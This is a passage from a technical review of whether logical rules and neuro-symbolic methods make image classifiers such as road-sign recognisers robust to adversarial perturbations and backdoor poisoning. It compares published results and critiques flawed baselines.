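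One experiment holds the labels fixed, and it suggests that the rules themselves create a trade-off. Li and colleagues compared ROCK, without adversarial training, with a version that found the same parts but only added up the network's confidence, ignoring which parts touched. Adding the rules and their weights lowered clean accuracy from 84.8% to 80.7% on Pascal-Part-C and from 69.8% to 66.7% on PartImageNet-C. Accuracy under attack rose from 19.4% to 28.2% on Pascal-Part-C at 1/255, and from 27.9% to 31.3% on PartImageNet-C at 0.5/255. Part of that gain may come from the difficulty of attacking the rule check, but this can't explain the loss of clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack.

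## Do logical rules in the training loss avoid the trade-off?

ROCK and the detector pipelines apply their rules every time they classify an image. Developers can also use rules only in training, by adding a penalty to the loss when the network's outputs break a rule. NeuroShield, a road-sign classifier from 2026, makes the strongest claim for this approach. Its reported accuracy on clean images is 98.5%, almost the same as a vanilla network's. Under PGD, it reports 56.00%, 17 points above ordinary adversarial training. But the adversarially trained baseline was faulty, and Singh and colleagues' network, which has no rules, had 87.49% accuracy under attack on the same dataset at the same budget. In more careful experiments on other images, rule penalties raised clean and robust accuracy by a few points at most. Using the rules to reject suspicious images helped more under attack but lowered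 clean accuracy.

### From a rule to a penalty

A rule is either true or false, but gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat the network's outputs as independent probabilities and calculate how likely they are to satisfy the rule. Their semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

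$$L_{\text{sem}}=-\log\sum_{x\,\models\,\alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i).$$

Here α is the rule and pᵢ is the network's probability that statement i is true. The sum covers every assignment x of true or false to the statements that satisfies the rule.

Suppose a network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 and "octagon" 0.2, and the rule is that every stop sign is an octagon. Only a stop sign that isn't an octagon breaks the rule, and this combination has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other combinations add up to 0.28, so the loss is −log 0.28, or 1.27. Raising "octagon" by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.032, and lowering "stop sign" by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.029. Since the two corrections reduce the loss almost equally, the network needs the image's label to learn which one is right.

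Xu and colleagues tested the loss with a simple rule, that each image belongs to exactly one class. With labels for only 100 MNIST digits, the rule raised accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%, because it let the network also learn from the unlabelled digits. A standard penalty for unconfident predictions reached 96.27% with 100 labels, so most of this gain didn't require a logical rule. With labels for every digit, accuracy was 99.36% with the rule and 99.34% without it. These results suggest that a rule will improve clean accuracy little on a fully labelled dataset such as GTSRB.

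### Rules that cover nearby images

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, translate rules about numerical comparisons into a loss. The main steps are

$$\begin{aligned}L(a\le b)&=\max(a-b,0),\\L(A\text{ and }B)&=L(A)+L(B),\\L(A\text{ or }B)&=L(A)\cdot L(B).\end{aligned}$$

DL2's loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. DL2 has no separate formula for "if A then B" and treats it as "not A, or B", as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains. Take the rule "if the probability of a stop sign is above 0.5, the probability of an octagon is at least 0.5". With the same outputs as before, 0.9 for the stop sign and 0.2 for the octagon, the loss is (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.12. If the octagon's probability rises to 0.5, the DL2 loss falls to zero, whereas the semantic loss would still be 0.60.

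DL2 can also require a rule to hold for every image within a perturbation budget, including images that aren't in the training set. Robustness itself can be such a rule:

$$\|x-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{score}_y(z)>\delta.$$

One DL2 rule requires the network to give the correct class y a score above δ on any image z within ε of the training image x. DL2 uses PGD to find images that break a rule and trains the network on them, so training with this rule is a form of adversarial training.

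With the octagon rule, PGD would instead look for altered images that the network classifies as stop signs but doesn't label as octagons. Even if no such images exist, the network can still misclassify images in ways that satisfy the rule, so rules about attributes need to be combined with adversarial training on the class labels, as NeuroShield does.

### How NeuroShield uses its rules

In *NeuroShield*, Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026) trained a slightly modified ResNet-18 on all 43 GTSRB classes for ten passes through the data. The network turns each picture into 512 numbers. One layer uses these numbers to choose the class, and several small networks, called attribute heads, use them to predict the sign's shape, colours, category and symbol. The attribute heads don't affect the choice of class directly, so they can improve it only by changing how the shared layers learn.

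The training loss has three parts. One is the usual cross-entropy loss for the class. Another is called a semantic loss, but it is quite different from the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues. It trains the network to divide its confidence equally among all classes with the same attributes, such as the eight speed limits. This conflicts with the cross-entropy loss, which trains the network to put full confidence in the correct limit. If the two had equal weights, their sum would be lowest when the network gave the correct limit 56% confidence and each of the other seven about 6%.

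The third part is a joint rule loss, which compares the network's confidence in the class, p_c, with its confidence in the attributes that the class should have, p_j:

$$L_{\text{joint}}=-\log\min\!\Big(\frac{\prod_j p_j^{\,w_j}}{p_c},\,1\Big).$$

This version leaves out two tiny constants that prevent division by zero and the logarithm of zero. The weights w_j increase for attributes that the network often gets wrong. If the network gives "stop sign" 0.9, "octagon" 0.2 and "red" 0.9, and both weights are 1, the ratio is 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues first tried a separate rule for each attribute, but this had little effect on robustness.

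The network can also reduce this loss by becoming less confident in the class. If it gives each of four correct attributes a probability of 0.95, their product is 0.81, so the loss penalizes any class confidence above 0.81 even when every answer is right. Both of the added losses therefore discourage high confidence. Softer labels alone made networks slightly more robust in the CIFAR-100 results for TE and ADR, so some of NeuroShield's gain may come from lower confidence rather than from the logical rules.

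The published total loss also has no separate term for attribute labels. If the heads learn only through the joint rule loss, they may learn to agree with the classifier instead of recognising shapes and colours independently.

### An impossible baseline

Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues compared eight ways of training the network and gave both attacks a budget of 8/255. "Mixed" here means adversarial training that also includes clean images.

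| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| FGSM | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM, mixed | 96.40% | 46.70% | 34.10% |
| PGD | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| PGD, mixed | 7.00% | 44.3% | 39.70% |
| Rules only | 97.90% | 38.30% | 19.90% |
| Rules and FGSM | 98.20% | 63.10% | 42.68% |
| Rules and PGD | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.00% |

The network trained with both rules and PGD has 0.17 points less clean accuracy than the vanilla network, a difference small enough to be chance. Its accuracy under PGD attack is 56.00%, which is 17.35 points higher than that of the network trained with PGD alone.

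Robust accuracy in the strict sense can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker may leave the image unchanged. The PGD-trained network has a clean accuracy of 4.5%, so its robust accuracy can't be the reported 38.65%. It is at most 4.5%, little better than the 2.3% expected from guessing among 43 classes. Adversarial training with PGD doesn't normally reduce clean accuracy this much. Singh and colleagues' PGD-trained network had a clean accuracy of 98.36% on the same dataset.

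Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that the strong attacks distorted how the network represents clean images. But the version with rules was trained on the same kind of attacked images and reached 98.5%. If the table is right, adding rules to the mixed PGD training raised clean accuracy by 91.5 points, far more than a consistency penalty could plausibly do. A mistake in the code is more likely, such as preparing clean and attacked test images differently. Alternatively, the network may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation, because PGD uses the correct label to choose it.

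Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues have posted only one version of their preprint, dated 19 January 2026, and it contains the faulty baselines. They say their code is public, so retraining the PGD baseline with it would be a good way to look for the error. Until someone finds the error, the results for the models trained with logical rules are also uncertain, because it may affect them too.

Even if those results are correct, they are poor for this dataset. Singh and colleagues' network had 0.14 points less clean accuracy than NeuroShield but 31 points more accuracy under PGD. A weaker attack probably doesn't explain the difference, since the vanilla networks scored similarly in the two studies, 25.5% in NeuroShield's and 19.9% in Singh and colleagues'. Ten passes through the data may be too few for adversarial training.

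The FGSM results allow a better comparison because their baselines have plausible clean accuracies. Adding rules to mixed FGSM training raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and accuracy under PGD by 8.6 points. This is the best evidence in the study that the rule losses improve both accuracies. It would be stronger with AutoAttack results and a control that had the attribute heads and softer labels but no rules. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues also don't give the number of PGD steps.

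Adding the rules without adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy by 0.77 points on clean images and by 5.6 points under PGD attacks. A rule such as "stop signs are octagonal" didn't by itself make the network rely on features that are hard to alter.

NeuroShield also doesn't clearly match LNL-MoEx, the transformer-based defence that its paper uses for comparison. LNL-MoEx scored up to 59.4% under PGD, but its designers used budgets as large as 1, so the two defences may not have faced the same attack. To compare them at a larger budget, Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues trained a version of NeuroShield with FGSM at a budget of 0.5. It scored 74.00% under FGSM and 25.00% under PGD. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the test used the same budget, an attacker could turn every picture into the same plain grey square, and no classifier could identify the signs. The 74.00% would then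 show only that a one-step attack failed to find this perturbation.

### Rejecting images that break the rules

A network can also use the rules after training to detect attacks. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, studied networks that can give one picture several labels, such as "cat" and "animal". If an attack makes the network label a motorbike "cat" but the network also keeps the label "vehicle", the labels contradict each other, and the system can reject the picture.

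For a rule such as "a cat is an animal", the penalty is p_cat(1 − p_animal), which has the same form as the octagon penalty in the earlier section on added knowledge. Training adds the average penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual loss. At prediction time, the system rejects a new image if its penalties add up to more than a threshold τ. Melacci and colleagues chose τ so that the system rejected about 10% of the images in a separate validation set.

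Rejection changes what the accuracy figures mean. Let c be the share of images that the system labels correctly, r the share it rejects and w the share it labels wrongly, so that c + r + w = 1. Melacci and colleagues count a rejection as a mistake on clean images and as a success on attacked ones:

$$\text{clean score}=c,\qquad\text{attacked score}=c+r=1-w.$$

The attacked score can therefore be higher than the clean one. One of their systems scored 93.2% on clean animal photographs and 99.9% under Square Attack. A system that rejected everything would score 0% on clean images and 100% under attack. The attacked score measures how often an attacker fails to cause a wrong answer. This is useful if a person can check the rejected images, but a self-driving car that rejects its image of a stop sign may still fail to stop.

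Melacci and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. One of their datasets contains photographs of seven kinds of animal, with further labels such as "bird" and "carnivore". Another is CIFAR-100 with labels for its 20 broader groups. The next table gives each system's lowest score under five white-box attacks: the four in AutoAttack and one that the researchers designed to account for the rules. Neural rejection is an earlier method that uses no rules and rejects images that look unlike the training data.

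| System | Animals, clean | Animals, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 98.6% | 12.9% | 59.4% | 26.0% |
| Rules in training | 99.1% | 18.0% | 60.0% | 28.3% |
| Rules for rejection | 92.7% | 36.8% | 57.4% | 31.1% |
| Rules for both | 93.2% | 60.7% | 56.7% | 37.6% |
| Neural rejection | 98.6% | 37.3% | 59.7% | 30.4% |

Using the rules only in training raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on both datasets, so these networks didn't trade one for the other. But accuracy under attack rose by only 5.1 and 2.3 points, and the attacks were limited to small perturbations, with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 for the animal dataset and 0.03 for CIFAR-100. The usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

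The benefit may also come partly from training on more images. Only 30% of the training images had labels, and the networks without rules could learn only from those. The networks with rules could use every image, because the rule penalty doesn't need labels. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that unlabelled images can raise clean and robust accuracy without any rules. A fair baseline would learn from the same images without rules, for example by self-training.

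A heavier penalty can bring back the trade-off. In a version for CIFAR-100 that retrained only the network's last layer, adding the rules with a penalty weight λ of 3 raised clean accuracy from 51.0% to 52.9% and the lowest accuracy under attack from 21.6% to 24.2%. Increasing λ to 10 lowered clean accuracy to 50.5%, below that of the network without rules, and raised the lowest accuracy under attack by only another 0.5 points.

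Rejection had a larger effect on both scores. Using the rules for training and rejection lowered clean accuracy on the animals by 5.4 points compared with the network without rules, and raised the attacked score by 47.8 points. Neural rejection did not lower clean accuracy. Its attacked score was slightly higher than that of the system that used rules only for rejection, but much lower than that of the one that also used them for training.

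### An attacker who respects the rules

An attacker who knows the rules can look for a wrong answer that doesn't break any of them. Melacci and colleagues designed an attack for this that lowers the score of a correct label and raises that of a wrong one while trying to keep the total rule penalty small. To get a motorbike classified as a cat, it also has to raise the score for "animal" and lower the score for "vehicle". This usually takes a larger perturbation, so the rules make the attack harder, but Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that it always succeeds if the perturbation budget is large enough.

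On the animal photographs, the system that used rules for both training and rejection scored 98.3% under a black-box version of this attack and 60.7% under the white-box version. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 60.2% and 37.6%. The black-box attacker knew neither the rules nor the network's weights, so the difference between the scores doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the rules secret. An attacker could guess most of the rules, since ones such as "a cat is an animal" are common knowledge, although Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers often won't know them.

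Attacks sometimes succeed without using the rules. The CIFAR-100 rules only link each class to its broader group, and Melacci and colleagues found that attacks often changed both together. The wrong class and wrong group then satisfied the rules, so the system had no basis for rejecting the image. Against the animal system that used rules only for rejection, an AutoAttack component that ignores the rules was slightly more harmful (a score of 36.8%) than the attack that took them into account (39.3%).

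The white-box attack was also limited to 50 steps, and AutoAttack's gradient attacks choose their step size better. An attack that combined their method with the rule penalty might lower the scores further, so 60.7% is only an upper bound on the share of attacks that the system would withstand.

Melacci and colleagues tested the effect of having fewer rules by removing the animal rules that mentioned mammals, birds or both. The systems that could reject images did better with more rules under the black-box attack, but there was no clear trend under the white-box attack, where the attacker knew the rules. When they altered four rules or added four false ones, networks trained with the resulting rules became less accurate under attack, although rejection still helped because most of the rules remained correct.

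Training with rules can also interfere with using them to detect attacks, because rejection works only if attacked images break the rules more than ordinary ones do. Melacci and colleagues enforce the rules only on the training images, so the network can still break them on other images. A method such as DL2 would search for those violations within the perturbation budget and train the network to remove them. If it succeeded, an attacked image could still get the wrong labels, but those labels would satisfy the rules and the system would accept the image.

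### Robustness as an adjustable rule

All the rules so far contain knowledge about the objects in the picture. Hu (2023), in *Controllable Robustness Training*, treats robustness itself as the rule, building on a method by Seo and colleagues (2021) for controlling how strongly a network follows a rule. In simplified form, the training loss is

$$(1-a)\,L_{\text{clean}}+a\,L_{\text{robust}},$$

where a is between 0 and 1. The robust loss comes from adversarial examples or from abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes interval bound propagation. In ordinary training with two losses, developers have to choose a in advance. Hu's method lets the user change the strength of the rule after training, and Hu reports a better balance between accuracy and robustness.

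This adds no knowledge beyond what ordinary adversarial training has. Its main advantage is that one network can offer several balances between accuracy and robustness, as Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network does. Zheng, Deng and Jiang (2025) have a similar aim in *A Tunable Framework for Joint Trade-Off Between Accuracy and Multi-Norm Robustness*, but they want to cover both sparse perturbations, which change a few pixels, and dense ones, which change many. They object that most earlier network designs can't change their balance after training.

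As with the Threat Conditional Network, a setting improves the frontier only if it beats separate networks trained for the same balance.

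## Do knowledge-based defences hold when the whole system is attacked?

The attacks on KEMLP and RNPC did not directly target either system's final decision. Many earlier defences looked strong under incomplete attacks but failed under better ones. The most direct evidence on systems that combine networks with rules comes from a 2025 study whose attacks had access to both. Exact rules made the systems more robust at adding and counting handwritten digits, but not at recognising objects, leaves or spoken words.

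### Gradient masking

If a defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, an attack such as PGD can fail even though a harmful perturbation exists. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes: steps such as rounding that have no useful gradient, random changes to the image that give a different gradient on every run, and very long chains of calculations that can make the gradient vanish or explode.

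An attacker can get around all three. With rounding, for example, the attacker runs the defence normally but ignores the rounding step when calculating the gradient. Rounding 0.62 to 0.6 hardly changes the value, so the gradient is slightly wrong but still useful. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

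They also warn that an attack is probably missing perturbations that exist if a one-step attack lowers accuracy more than a many-step one, if a black-box attack lowers it more than a white-box one, or if the model keeps some accuracy when perturbation size is unlimited.

Designers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which the designers had tested this way. The paper's new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, and most were no more robust than an undefended baseline. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

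Two of the thirteen defences resemble knowledge-based systems. One used error-correcting codes, as RNPC does, and the other relied on differences between several networks, as KEMLP does. Their failure means that a designer's own tests are weak evidence of robustness. It doesn't prove that RNPC or KEMLP would fail, and Tramèr and colleagues don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. They argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, so running AutoAttack on a system with rules isn't enough to show that it is robust.

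### What a complete attack includes

A complete attack targets the final decision. Let S_c(x) be the score of class c after the system has applied its rules, and let y be the correct class. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{c\ne y}\;\big[S_c(x+\delta)-S_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

If this is above zero, the system gives a wrong answer. The scores depend on the main classifier, all the detectors and the rules, so the search has to account for all of them. If the system can reject an image, the attacker must also avoid rejection.

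An attack on something other than the final decision can hit its target perfectly and still leave the decision unchanged. Chen and Zhao report that their attacks often reduced accuracy on the attacked attribute to 0% at large budgets, but RNPC is designed to correct a single wrong attribute. PGD could attack the class score directly, because RNPC calculates that score by multiplying and adding probabilities, so it has a gradient PGD can follow.

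KEMLP is harder to attack because it uses GrabCut to cut out the sign and reduces each detector's output to yes or no. An attacker could run these steps normally, but calculate the gradient as if the cut-out region were fixed and each detector gave a probability p instead of a yes or no. For a two-class version of KEMLP, the gradient of the log-odds is then

$$2w_*\nabla p_*+\sum_i w_i\nabla p_i+\sum_j w_j\nabla p_j.$$

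Gürel and colleagues followed only the first term, which comes from the main classifier, and not the two sums, which come from the permissive and preventative detectors. An attack that followed the full expression would use the perturbation budget on whichever parts contribute most to the decision.

Tramèr and colleagues also recommend looking for one or two parts whose failure would break the defence. In KEMLP, GrabCut is an obvious candidate. A careful test would therefore combine attacks on the whole system, attacks on important parts and gradient-free attacks, and count an image as robust only if none of them succeeds.

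### When rules spread an error

A rule can correct a fooled network, but it can also spread that network's mistake to one that was right. In *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, Teso (2019) gives an example with two handwritten digits, each from 1 to 4, that must add up to 5. The pictures show a 1 and a 4. The network gives the first picture a 90% probability of being a 1 and a 10% probability of being a 2, and only slightly favours 4 for the second. In this case, the rule raises the probability of the correct pair from about 23% to 90%.

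An attacker then alters only the first picture, so that the network gives 2 a probability of 90% and 1 a probability of 10%. Without the rule, the system answers (2, 4), which has one mistake. With the rule, which is true, it must choose a pair that adds up to 5, so it answers (2, 3) and gets both digits wrong.

The rule would correct the attacked digit if the network gave the correct second digit a high enough probability. If it gave 4 a probability of 97% and the other three digits 1% each, the system would still answer (1, 4), with a probability of about 92%.

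The same thing can happen with a stop sign. Suppose the main classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.7, but an attack makes the octagon detector give "octagon" only 0.01. If the two answers must agree, the system compares the probability that both are true with the probability that both are false:

$$\frac{0.7\times0.01}{0.7\times0.01+0.3\times0.99}=\frac{0.007}{0.304}\approx0.023.$$

The main classifier was right, but the rule reduced the probability of "stop sign" from 70% to 2.3%. The table compares this with two other attacks on a real stop sign. The last column uses a weighted rule that multiplies the probability of any disagreement by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, instead of forbidding it.

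| Part that the attack fools | Main classifier, "stop sign" | Detector, "octagon" | Final "stop sign", strict rule | Final "stop sign", weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon detector | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.47 |
| Main classifier | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.977 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.14 |

The strict rule always follows whichever part is more confident, so it corrects an error if that part is right and spreads one if that part is wrong. An attacker can therefore try to make the weakest part confidently wrong. The weighted rule reduces both effects.

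One-way rules, like those in KEMLP, spread only some errors. With a strict permissive rule, the probability of "stop sign" stays at 0.70 when the detector misses the octagon, but a false octagon on another sign can cause that sign to be misclassified as a stop sign. A strict preventative rule has the opposite weakness, because a missed octagon reduces the probability of "stop sign" to 0.023.

Adding detectors helps if the attack doesn't affect them. Suppose a third network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the word STOP being present, and all three answers must agree. This exactly cancels the octagon detector's 0.01, and the probability of "stop sign" returns to 0.70. If the same perturbation also hides the word, the third network makes the error worse.

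Teso concludes that making one network robust is not enough, and that even making every network robust may not be enough, because a single successful attack can still spread through the rules. He also suggests that knowing the rules could help an attacker choose which network to fool. His paper proves that rules can spread errors, but it contains no experiments to measure how often they do.

### Attacks on networks and rules together

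Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) report such measurements in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They used Scallop, a programming language in which a network's outputs feed into a logic program. Scallop can calculate gradients through the program, so their white-box attacks could target the complete system. For each task, they compared the Scallop system with an ordinary network that had the same main layers but learned the final step from data.

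One MNIST task was to add several digits, and the other was to count how many of them were a 3 or a 4. The CIFAR-10 program identified the object from 11 yes-or-no concepts, such as "has wheels". The leaf program used shape, edge and texture. The Pathfinder task was to decide whether a path connects two dots in a drawing. The speech program recognised 13 short words from their sounds.

Richards and colleagues report the share of clean accuracy lost to each attack, which the table below converts to accuracy under attack. They tried several versions of each Scallop program, and the table includes the one with the highest accuracy under attack. All attack budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

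| Task | Budget | Clean, network | Clean, rules | Attacked, network | Attacked, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 digits | 0.03 | 97.5% | 97.8% | 79.9% | 91.3% |
| Adding 5 digits | 0.03 | 28.3% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 86.3% |
| Counting, 5 digits | 0.03 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 66.9% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 77.2% | 71.3% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Leaves | 2/255 | 86.3% | 80.9% | 34.5% | 26.0% |
| Pathfinder | 0.03 | 72.6% | 72.7% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
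| Speech | 0.001 | 86.2% | 85.5% | 29.0% | 16.2% |

On the digit tasks, the rules raised accuracy under attack without lowering accuracy on clean images. The large difference in adding five digits is misleading because the ordinary network never learned the task. Counting is a fairer test because both systems were almost always right on clean images. On that task, the system with rules was 24.6 points more accurate under attack.

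Richards and colleagues attribute the rules' benefit to replacing a learned calculation, which an attacker can exploit, with an exact one. This advantage grew with the number of digits. The rules didn't correct misread digits. When digits are added, a single wrong one changes the total, and the program can't detect the error. Exact calculation is unlikely to help much with road signs, where the difficult part is recognising the sign rather than calculating something from it.

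Rules also made up for missing data. When Richards and colleagues used rules and only 5% of the data to train the three-digit counting system, it had 86.0% accuracy under attack, close to the 88.9% of an ordinary network trained on the full dataset. This fits the idea that knowledge can replace some of the examples that robust learning needs. Rules did not have this benefit on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network had higher clean accuracy at every amount of data tested.

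The CIFAR-10 concepts were a poor choice for robustness. Richards and colleagues chose as few as they could while still giving every class a different combination, so eight of the ten classes differ from another class in only one concept. Cats differ from dogs only in having retractable claws, and deer differ from horses only in having antlers. Under RNPC's formula, no errors can be corrected when two classes differ in only one concept. A larger set of overlapping concepts might have done better, though they would have to be visible in small photographs.

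In Pathfinder, the network learned to satisfy the program without finding the path. It switched a single dot on or off in the program's input to produce the right answer, and the rest of its output was much the same for every picture. Clean accuracy was as good as the ordinary network's, but accuracy under attack fell to 2.1%. The program's logic was correct, but its inputs no longer represented what its designers intended, a failure researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Inspecting the dots and paths revealed the shortcut, but measuring clean accuracy did not.

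These results are limited evidence about the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. None of the networks were adversarially trained, so the study can't show whether rules are better than the standard defence. A budget of 0.03 is small for MNIST, where researchers often use 0.1 or 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network was weak, with 77.2% clean accuracy, compared with 95.09% for Hou and Liu's vanilla network of the same type. Richards and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, which could lower the scores of the systems with rules further.

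### Poisoned training data

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) studies a different threat, the backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds altered examples with false labels to the training data. The trained model behaves normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch. Resistance to this attack differs from robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attacker has changed the model itself and doesn't need to search for a new perturbation for each image.

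They used DeepProbLog, another system that combines neural networks with logic, and compared it with ordinary neural networks that had the same image encoder. In the arithmetic tasks, the system reads one digit from a picture and either adds it to or multiplies it by a number the attacker can't alter. The clothing task is to identify an item that must be compatible with a second, known item. The driving task is to choose actions based on a traffic scene.

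Corallo and colleagues found that protection depends on whether the rules allow the answer that the attacker wants. They call the relevant measure reachability:

$$\mathcal R(t)=\max_z\;\Pr_c\big[K(z,c)=t\big].$$

Here t is the attacker's target, z is what the network recognises in the picture, c is the trusted information and K is the rule. Reachability is the largest share of inputs that a trigger can turn into t if the trigger always makes the network recognise the same thing.

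In multiplication, a trigger that makes the network read 0 always gives 0, so the reachability of 0 is 100%. A trigger that makes it read 8 gives 24 only if the trusted number is 3, which is about one time in ten. No two digits multiply to 13, so the reachability of 13 is 0%. The table shows how often a patch produced the target after the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data.

| Task and target | Reachability | Success, ordinary network | Success, with rules |
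|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication, 24 | 10.2% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| Addition, 9 | 10.5% | 99.8% | 9.8% |
| Clothing, bag | 81.2% | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| Driving, stop | 100% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Driving, forward and stop | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

The rules prevented the car from choosing to drive forward and stop at the same time, but not from stopping when it shouldn't. They also gave little protection on most tasks when any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. By that measure, the patch succeeded 92.6% of the time with rules and 98.4% without them on the addition task, and 95.7% with rules and 94.6% without them on the driving task.

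The image encoder still learned the trigger. With only 1% of the training data poisoned, pictures with the trigger formed a separate group in DeepProbLog's internal representation, earlier than in the ordinary network. The rules blocked some of the consequences but didn't make the network's perception more robust.

The low success rates don't apply to attacks that alter each image separately. An attacker who knows the trusted number c could make the network read 9 − c, so that every sum is 9. The attack would then reach its target in 100% of cases instead of about 10%. In multiplication, the target 24 would be reachable for four of the ten trusted numbers instead of one. Only targets that are not the product of two digits, such as 13, would be unreachable for every trusted number.

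### Independent tests of the published defences

Neither Richards and colleagues nor Corallo and colleagues tested KEMLP, CARE, RNPC, ROCK or NeuroShield. A limited search for independent evaluations published since 2025 found only these two studies and no replication of any of the five defences by another team. Corallo and colleagues cite the road-sign system of Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues as an example of rules designed for one task, but they didn't attack it. They also cite a method by Manginas and colleagues for formally verifying probabilistic neuro-symbolic models against bounded perturbations.
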